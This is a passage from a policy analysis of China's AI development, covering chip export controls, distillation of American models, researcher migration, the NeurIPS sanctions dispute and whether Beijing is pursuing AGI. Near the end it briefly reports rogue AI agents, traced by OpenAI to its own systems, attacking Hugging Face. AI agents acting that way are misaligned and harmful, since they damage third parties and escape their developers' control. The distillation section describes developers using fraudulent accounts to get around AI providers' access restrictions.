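Renting chips was probably the largest developers' most important workaround. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It thought Chinese companies were probably renting in the United States too, but preferred other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, the November rule may push some of them towards American data centres, where the American government could at least monitor what they do.

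In October the Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, assuming that renting stayed legal. If renting became illegal, a company that depended on rented chips for all its largest training runs would lose much more than a third of its useful compute.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that his company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Executives on earnings calls have some interest in blaming delays on Washington, but Tencent trails its domestic rivals in AI models and gains little by exaggerating a problem they all share.

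The report that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model is harder to interpret. Reuters published it within about a week of the rule taking effect, when data centres still had nearly three months to apply for licences. Some may have cut off Chinese customers early, especially since BIS was claiming that past rentals had been illegal. But a flagship model takes months to train, so part of the delay may have started before the rule.

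Much less is known about smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Criminal cases confirm that the trade is large. Sun mentions a $160 million network that American authorities broke up in December 2025 and a prosecution announced in March 2026 that involved $2.5 billion. We can't use these sums to calculate how many chips reached China, because some schemes go undetected and authorities may have stopped some of the shipments in the schemes they caught.

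The National Law Review asks why anyone would have smuggled chips when renting them appeared to be legal. Some buyers evidently smuggled them anyway, perhaps to keep their data inside China. Now that renting is restricted, more companies have a reason to smuggle.

### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because a student model can imitate good answers without the trial and error needed to find them. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, to assign a higher probability to each successive word of those replies. In the original version, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to the words it did not choose. Commercial services seldom reveal these probabilities, so a rival usually has to work from the text alone, though it can also have the teacher grade the student's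 answers.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to the Shanghai company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs.

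These numbers do not show how much the accused companies gained. DeepSeek's share is so small that it can hardly account for the company's general progress. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are also tiny next to the trillions of words in a frontier model's initial training. But a small set of excellent examples can make a large difference later, when a developer teaches the model to write code or use tools.

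Kimi K3, which Moonshot released five months after Anthropic's accusation, is difficult to explain by distillation alone. Any developer with enough accounts could have questioned the same American models, yet very few have built anything as good. Moonshot still needed a strong base model and the chips and engineers to train it. Copied answers also become less useful in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback on the results. Distillation could still have brought K3 forward by some months. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would roughly double without American models to follow, which suggests that following them helps a lot, but this includes reading published research as well as copying outputs.

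OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have formed a coalition to make distillation harder, and a bill in Congress would protect AI companies from antitrust suits for sharing information about distillation campaigns. In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) argues that the companies can clearly detect distillation, because they repeatedly complain about it afterwards, and that sharing information would let them interrupt it sooner. He still thinks access to hardware matters more.

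### Are the controls working?

Uren's main evidence comes from two journalists, Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, who visited Chinese AI companies in May 2026. They wrote that nearly every researcher they met complained of having too little advanced compute to train and run models. The complaints are credible, and they came before the rule on renting. But American researchers want more chips too, and a complaint doesn't show how much the controls slow a company down. The reactions of Tencent and Alibaba in November are better evidence, because they followed a specific change in the rules and came with revised spending plans.

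The lag between Chinese and American models has not clearly grown since 2023, but this does not prove that the chip controls have failed. Chinese developers might have caught up without them. For most of the period, the largest Chinese developers could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, so the stable lag is better evidence that the controls leaked than that compute does not matter.

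Critics also say that the controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that they had prompted a national effort to build a nearly complete domestic supply chain for chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Whether this hurts the United States depends mostly on the controls on manufacturing equipment. As long as SMIC cannot expand freely, buyers will spend much of the extra money on the same limited supply of chips. If China learns to make the equipment itself, the United States will find it much harder to keep its lead in chips.

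Sun's objection is political: he argues that companies cut off from foreign chips come to depend on state-subsidised computing power, which gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities. In his account, they then look for other ways to gain capability, including distilling American models, and Washington responds with tighter controls that deepen the dependence. The recent budget changes fit the first part of this loop, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance already used some domestic chips and began shifting more of their spending to them after Washington restricted the alternative. The later steps have less support. Sun does not compare companies that rely on subsidised chips with those that do not, and he leaves open whether distillation results more from Chinese incentives or from easy access to American models. He also concedes that the loop breaks if domestic chips become too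 weak to train competitive models.

The controls may also harm talks on AI safety, given the resentment that Graylin and colleagues found in Shanghai. The November rule did not stop the two presidents from talking, however. Trump and Xi met on the day it took effect, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The damage may be greater among the officials and scientists who would have to share technical information, but there is little evidence either way. Some strategists would offer to relax the controls in exchange for safety commitments, which would appeal to Beijing only if it still wanted American chips.

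## Where do China's AI researchers train and work, and why does it matter?

Most leading AI researchers who studied in China now work there, and many have never worked or studied abroad. But most Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States by 2019 have stayed, and American AI companies depend on people like them. Meta named 11 researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. Seven were born in China, according to an internal memo cited in Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

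Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, and an engineer who knows these methods can take them to another country. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries most about tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. Export controls on chips don't stop this kind of transfer, so the US and Chinese governments have also started to restrict the movement of researchers.

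### Where the authors of leading papers work

Most of the data come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), perhaps the most prestigious conference in the field. Analysts look up the careers of a sample of its authors and use the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to where that author comes from.

The Paulson Institute, an American organisation that promotes ties with China, studied 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) summarise the results in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*. In 2026 Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, published a study of 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40 percent of that year's authors. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the Carnegie study's main findings and its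 comparison with 2022.

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Had a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Worked in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The Paulson Institute's own figures for 2022 were slightly different, with 42 percent of authors in the United States and 28 percent in China. By either set of figures, China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025.

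The studies count authors, so a student with one accepted paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. They also favour universities. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua University top Carnegie China's ranking of workplaces. The American companies that build frontier models keep much of their best work secret, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. By 2025 China had passed the United States in these author counts, but its best models were still about seven months behind. The figures are therefore a better guide to the size of China's research workforce than to who can build the strongest model.

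### Why most emigrants stay abroad while most graduates stay home

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

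Since 87 percent of the group stayed over six years, the United States lost about 2.3 percent of it a year, assuming a constant rate, including about 1.7 percent a year to China. The rate was similar in an earlier, calmer period. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91 percent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in America were still there five years later, a loss of 1.9 percent a year.

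If the sample of 100 were drawn at random from a larger population, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, a loss of 1.3 to 3.9 percent a year. The six-year average could also hide a rise in departures near the end of that period.

The high rate of staying and China's growing share of authors are compatible because they describe different people. Everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up had moved to America by 2019, and many had since become professors there. A student who graduates in Beijing in 2025 has no such ties to the United States and can do advanced research without leaving China.

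In 2025, 57 percent of authors had a first degree from China, and 69 percent of those worked there. By a rough calculation from the table, about 39 percent of all authors had therefore studied and worked in China, while 18 percent had studied there and worked abroad. The share working abroad was 20 percent in 2022 and 18 percent in 2019. Because that share has stayed roughly the same while the conference has grown quickly, the number of Chinese-educated researchers abroad has probably risen. China's gain came almost entirely from graduates who never left or who came back after a foreign degree.

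Returning to China has become more common among Chinese AI researchers who studied abroad. The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors found that 12 percent of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned in 2019, compared with 28 percent in 2025, according to *归国者*, a Business Times article on returnees. The 87 percent figure is compatible with this because it covers a different group. The Economist's 2025 group includes people who finished their studies after 2019, whom Sheehan and Zhuang could not include. Sheehan and Zhuang also left out anyone who had gone home before 2019.

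The main risk for the United States is therefore that fewer people arrive. A computer science professor at a leading American public university said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Lee also thinks a shrinking supply of doctoral students may do more damage than the departures, because many senior researchers in America today first came as students.

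### Where DeepSeek found its researchers

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that succeeded with people trained in China. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart tested this for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, by looking up the careers of the 356 people named on the company's seven main papers, up to V4 in April 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

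The share with purely Chinese careers could be from 41 percent, if all 85 authors without known affiliations had worked or studied abroad, to 65 percent, if none had. The estimated share was slightly higher a year earlier, at 55.2 percent, when Johnston and Zegart studied 223 authors from the first five papers.

Foreign experience seems to be more common near the top of the company. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, though a few heavily cited researchers can raise an average a great deal. Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the first edition of the study, that 63 percent of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

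The Hoover Institution draws two lessons for American policy: the United States trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Its data support the second much better than the first. Of the authors in its sample who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. But the sample included only people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it would miss a Chinese graduate of Stanford who took a job at Google and stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is the better guide to how many leave, because it started with people who were in America and tracked where they went.

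Stricter American visa rules could not have kept DeepSeek from hiring the 145 people who had never held a position abroad. Those people could still read American papers and learn from colleagues who had been overseas.

### The returnees of 2025 and 2026

Senior researchers have recently left leading American AI companies for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google, now leads AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. In January 2026 Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, joined Alibaba. The Business Times notes that returnees are still fairly few, but that many hold important positions.

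Sheehan and Zhuang found the same pattern in their sample. Of the ten researchers who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology groups and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Even a loss of 2 percent a year can matter when the people leaving include founders like him.

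Chinese recruiters now look for such people inside American companies. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut a tenth of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun booked a trip to California, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. Some of his clients let him promise pay that matches or exceeds Silicon Valley's. Times Higher Education, however, reports that American packages are often two or three times as large as Chinese ones. Both may be right if Chinese companies match American pay only for the few people they want most.

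Researchers also return to China for reasons besides money. Returnees told Mint that it was harder for Chinese people to reach leadership roles in American workplaces, and some wanted more professional freedom. Zhang Kai, a biologist who left Yale for a Chinese state university in 2026, said that one of his doctoral students had been unable to enter the United States during Trump's first term. Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to head a new AI institute in Beijing, told a friend that China gave him resources he could never have got in America.

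Statistics that aren't specific to AI also point to more people returning to China. The Chinese recruitment platform Zhaopin reported that the number of recent graduates coming home to look for work rose 12 percent in 2025 and had more than doubled since 2018. A Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in all sciences counted 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* also reports that the quality of local collaborators' work, measured by citations, rises about 8 percent in the year they work with a returnee and about 15 percent three years later. One extra returnee at a typical institution is linked to a gain of about 17 percent among local scientists who never worked with a returnee. This last result is surprisingly large, but institutions that attract returnees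 may also be improving for other reasons, such as bigger budgets.

China has had much less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The United States can recruit from the whole world, while China relies on its own graduates and on Chinese people who return from abroad.

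### American limits on Chinese researchers

In 2018, during Trump's first term, the United States began restricting some student visas. Officials also discussed banning Chinese students altogether, and applicants waited a long time for visa renewals. That year the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. It ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, and many of its best-known cases collapsed.

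For years, Washington has also refused visas to some graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. Trump's second administration has started to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to the Chinese government, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers in general.

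The rules also affect people with valid visas. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers are afraid to leave the United States because officials might not let them back in. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia that they were considering a job at ByteDance because it was now possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too.

### Chinese limits on leaving

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed similar limits on sensitive researchers and executives of state-owned companies. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted the same day that Reuters could not immediately confirm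 it. But it fits an earlier Wall Street Journal report, repeated by The Business Times, that officials had been advising top AI experts since early 2025 not to visit the United States.

A new regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is better documented because the State Council published the text. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* provides an unofficial translation. Under Article 13, investors may not transfer technology whose export China bans by "dispatching technical personnel abroad", organising staff to work overseas, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training overseas. They need permission to transfer technology in these ways if its export is only restricted.

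The regulation covers people and companies that invest abroad, and Article 13 applies only to technology that Chinese export law already controls, so it does not stop every Chinese engineer from taking a foreign job. Penalties include fines, forced sales of assets and bans on outbound investment for one to three years, according to *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Separate rules allow the authorities to impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security.

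### The Manus case

Some observers think the regulation was partly a reaction to Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, though neither the text nor the official explanation mentions the company. Manus began in China, moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese operations. A person close to the company gave The Business Times two reasons for the move. The US government had started to examine Manus after it took money from Benchmark, an American investment firm, and Anthropic, whose Claude models Manus relied on, had stopped serving users in China.

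Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. On 8 January, China's Ministry of Commerce said it and other departments would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March, the authorities barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the companies to undo the sale. Meta had already merged Manus into its own operations by then, according to the law firm O’Melveny (2026).

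The Business Times reports that Chinese regulators objected because Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and related data out of the country. The order therefore affects any Chinese founder who hopes to move a team abroad and sell to an American buyer. Registering in Singapore did not protect Manus, and the founders were within reach of the Chinese police when the dispute began.

Other companies have already changed their plans. MiroMind, an AI company backed by the investor Chen Tianqiao, had arranged Japanese and Singaporean work visas for some of its Chinese researchers so they could use computing power overseas. Regulators warned the company in March. Chen then separated its Chinese and foreign businesses, banned them from sharing code and moved fewer staff between them. He said he had once believed he could bring Chinese and foreign researchers together, but that companies now had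 little choice except to pick a side.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 a mistake by NeurIPS's organisers showed how quickly politics can disrupt ordinary scientific contact. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and has to follow American sanctions law. In a handbook published on 23 March, it said that it could not accept papers from anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals list, or from people affiliated with them. But the handbook linked to a much broader government database that included Chinese technology companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, so researchers at those companies appeared to be banned.

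On 25 March, the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any work for it, and threatened to drop it from its list of recommended conferences, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, a report in Chinese state media. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call for a boycott a day later.

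On 27 March NeurIPS apologised, corrected the link and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It said it had meant to apply only the narrower list, which The Wire China says is aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) announced that the association would stop funding trips to NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements when scholars apply for its own projects. The association did not withdraw these measures after the apology. However, it still recognises the academic influence of such papers if Chinese scholarly societies have evaluated them fairly.

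Researchers had to guess how much this would hurt their careers. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared others would see submitting as politically incorrect. He added that national scientific bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

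NeurIPS has scheduled its 2026 conference for Sydney from 6 to 12 December (NeurIPS, *Australasian AI Research Gatherings*, 2026). If fewer Chinese authors take part, the next talent study based on the conference will make China look weaker even if no researchers have moved. Analysts will need to check other conferences before concluding that China has become weaker.

American and Chinese scientists had been collaborating less for several years before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that cooperation between the two countries on AI peaked in 2019. They still work together a great deal. A study by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI research, found that Americans and Chinese have written papers together more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft alone co-authored at least 92 important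 papers with Chinese organisations.

### Espionage and the cost of suspicion

American policymakers face a trade-off in admitting Chinese AI researchers. These researchers do much of the AI research in the United States, and admitting them maintains the personal contacts that exchanges on AI safety depend on. But some of them may take valuable knowledge to a rival, either by stealing it or by changing jobs.

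Nobody knows how much theft there is. Metz and Tan write that the fear of it is "not unfounded", citing a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. But they do not say the hacker was Chinese, and an outside hacker does not need a job at the company. The case is a better argument for computer security than for hiring fewer Chinese researchers. Chinese developers can also learn a lot from published papers and distillation, which do not require anyone to move.

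Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie follow-up, told Nikkei Asia that the share of Chinese researchers involved in economic espionage cannot be known. He argues that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that it is very hard to imagine thefts worth that much. This is a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against narrow precautions, because a company can restrict access to its most sensitive files without losing a third of its research. A single theft could also be worth far more than an average researcher's output if it included the trained parameters of a frontier model.

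The harm done by suspicion is better documented. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Companies can also drive people away. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat. Yao stayed with an American company, but others may not.

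Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, seeks a middle course in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. He opposes discrimination by nationality and wants more research funding. He also suggests that people who received publicly funded strategic training could face cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or a duty to report later jobs. These conditions would apply regardless of nationality, which makes them fairer than screening by origin, but they might deter the foreign students he wants to attract.

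China wants its researchers abroad to come home, but under reported travel rules, a specialist who returns may now need permission to leave again. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China and co-wrote its study, told The Business Times that rewards work much better than restrictions for keeping talent. Dai Mingjie, a policy researcher in Guangzhou, defends the controls as "defensive and limited". The rules are too recent for any data on returning researchers to show their effect.

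## What does China want from AI, and is it racing to build AGI?

China's leaders have publicly committed to spreading AI through the economy and depending less on foreign technology. They have said much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work. Some Chinese companies and city governments openly pursue AGI, but analysts disagree about whether the national leadership is also pursuing it.

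It is hard to tell from spending alone which of the three aims China is pursuing. A government that only wanted wide adoption would still build data centres, and one that only wanted self-reliance would still subsidise chips. To show that China is racing to build AGI, an analyst needs evidence that the other two aims don't explain.

Chinese developers also tend to use the term AGI modestly. In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues found that laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals.

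### A disputed translation

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that China is pursuing AGI. It traces the aim to the 2017 national AI plan, citing a line about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

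DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by specialists, renders what appears to be the same line of the plan as "data-driven common AI data models and theories." It appeared long before anyone argued about a Chinese race to AGI. The line is only one item in a long list of research topics, so it is weak evidence of a national goal under either translation.

### What the official texts commit the state to

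| Text | Main commitments | Wording on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | World-leading AI by 2030 | The disputed research line |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Adoption of AI devices and agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | None |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI throughout the economy; breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies | "exploring pathways towards general AI" |
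| Xi's speech in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Open source, help for developing countries, AI under human control | None |

The State Council's 2017 plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In the official English version of his Shanghai speech, Xi (2026) put the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more already. If the two figures cover the same industries, China reached the target about four years early.

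One research goal in the 2017 plan is systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This sounds closer to AGI, but the plan lists it under hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together, so the goal doesn't describe a machine that would replace people at most work.

The AI Plus initiative has much more concrete targets. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated into English by CSET, covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The adoption targets apply to AI agents and "smart terminal devices", a category that includes phones, cars, home appliances and wearables. China could therefore get much of the way to its 90 percent adoption target by selling new phones and cars.

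The State Council did promise to support research, including new model architectures, several technical approaches and very large computing clusters. But Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) summarises a January panel at which Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, described the initiative as emphasising adoption rather than AGI. The initiative's text supports his description better than the Jamestown Foundation's claim that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". That claim treats agents and large models as AGI, and by that standard any country with an AI adoption policy is pursuing AGI.

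The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is harder to dismiss. In the English translation from WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, the clause on general AI comes at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and other technologies that the state will encourage. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium takes the word "exploring" as a hedge, because planners may doubt that making current models larger is the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but as a project in brain science.

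The clause is a small part of a document whose draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. It could still have large effects. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that priorities in five-year plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting officials. Local officials may therefore start AGI programmes whether or not the planners had AGI in mind.

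The wording on chips is far more forceful. The planners promised "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other technologies. They did not say what the measures would be, but Trivium China found a possible explanation in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's journal, where an article compared such measures to the American and European chip laws, with their large subsidies and local production requirements. The government also named semiconductors a "pillar industry" in its annual work report.

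Xi did not mention AGI in his July speech in Shanghai. He called for open source and wider use of AI, said that AI must always remain under human control, and urged governments to refine measures to "forestall loss of control". He was addressing foreign guests, many from developing countries, so he was very unlikely to announce a race. He had sounded more competitive at home in April 2025, when he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Neither statement sets an AGI target, but the earlier one suggests that the cooperative tone in Shanghai was partly for his foreign audience.

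### Who in China is trying to build AGI?

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict strong demand for it. The Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that talks more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about AGI.

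That may understate the interest, because Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally have AGI as a long-term goal. They also report that DeepSeek is adding images and other kinds of data to its models because it thinks AGI requires them. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, so it has less reason than Alibaba to talk about AGI to increase sales.

City and provincial governments provide the best evidence of state support for AGI. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned to China from abroad. It aims to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which seems to go beyond ordinary industrial policy. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems.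 The Five-Year Plan used almost the same words three years later, so national planners may have adopted a local slogan.

Other local programmes have used the label for more ordinary work. Inner Mongolia held a "general artificial intelligence" application contest with more than 120 companies in 2023, and Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of a similar contest if they set up there. These contests aimed to find uses for AI and attract business, which fits the translation "general-purpose" better than "AGI".

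Some Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI through embodied AI, in which a system with a body improves by acting in the physical world. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes this approach. American companies put more hope in AI that automates AI research. Anyone who looks only for giant language models could therefore miss part of the Chinese effort, although the government also wants robots for factories and elderly care.

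### How much money is behind it?

American companies are spending on AI at a scale no Chinese developer has matched. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, and have since raised their plans. Brookings also cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

The four American companies average more than $160 billion each, while Tencent's planned Nvidia budget for 2027 was at least $4 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Tencent's figure covers purchases from a single supplier and the American figure covers far more than chips. Even so, Chinese developers would struggle to win a race that depended mainly on the size of data centres.

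However, the chip shortage keeps Chinese companies from spending as much as they would like, so low spending does not show that China lacks interest in AGI.

Public money is harder to add up because it comes through ministries, cities, state investors and tax relief. In the AI Plus text, the State Council promised more government funding and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return, but it reserved none of this for AGI. The state's stake in DeepSeek is closer to AGI funding because DeepSeek openly wants to build AGI, but the state may have bought the stake to keep control of a national champion.

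### Did the events of 2026 change minds in Beijing?

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April gave Chinese leaders a reason to take advanced AI more seriously, and some specialists noticed a change by July. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it a prominent place in this one.

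The timing does not clearly show that Mythos prompted the speech. Arcesati notes that Xi had already warned about loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. The rogue agents that attacked Hugging Face cannot explain the speech either, since OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, three days after it. Lu's explanation is that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but became more pressing as they approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is sincere or a way to win trust abroad.

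Even a sincere shift would not mean that Xi now expects AGI. Arcesati doubts that the leadership worries, as foreign safety researchers do, about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. She cites an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech, in which human control included preserving human judgment and power. A leader who did come to believe in AGI might want to slow it down as well as build it first.

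### What the army wants

The 2017 plan made military-civil fusion, in which civilian and military organisations share research platforms and transfer technology to each other, part of AI policy. It lists national defence among the uses of AI, alongside the economy and social services.

The military magazine Janes reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritizes the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and information networks. The plan's civilian and military parts also overlap. For example, its list of commercial spaceflight projects includes "active space defense" and swarm control.

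None of these military uses requires AGI. Drones can coordinate and software can sort intelligence without matching people at most work, so military demand is poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI. But military-civil fusion gives the army a way to obtain what civilian laboratories invent, so foreign governments have reason to worry about a civilian AGI programme even if the army did not ask for it.

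### Adoption now, AGI later?

Those who think China is racing to adopt AI rely on what Chinese officials and their advisers say and fund. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that most influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. It also casts doubt on whether the top leaders consider AGI desirable. The article predates the Five-Year Plan, but the plan's phrase "exploring pathways" fits the advisers' uncertainty.

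The Jamestown Foundation argues that AI adoption and the pursuit of AGI support each other, so Beijing does not have to choose between them. In its view, adoption gives the Communist Party economic growth and legitimacy, while frontier research gives it control over the most powerful technology. This is a fair objection to treating adoption as proof that Beijing has no interest in AGI. It does not show that China is racing, because a government can fund long-term research without urgency.

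In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between two imagined speakers, a sceptic points out that the government's earlier enthusiasm for AI, in the years after 2017, centred on narrow applications: facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

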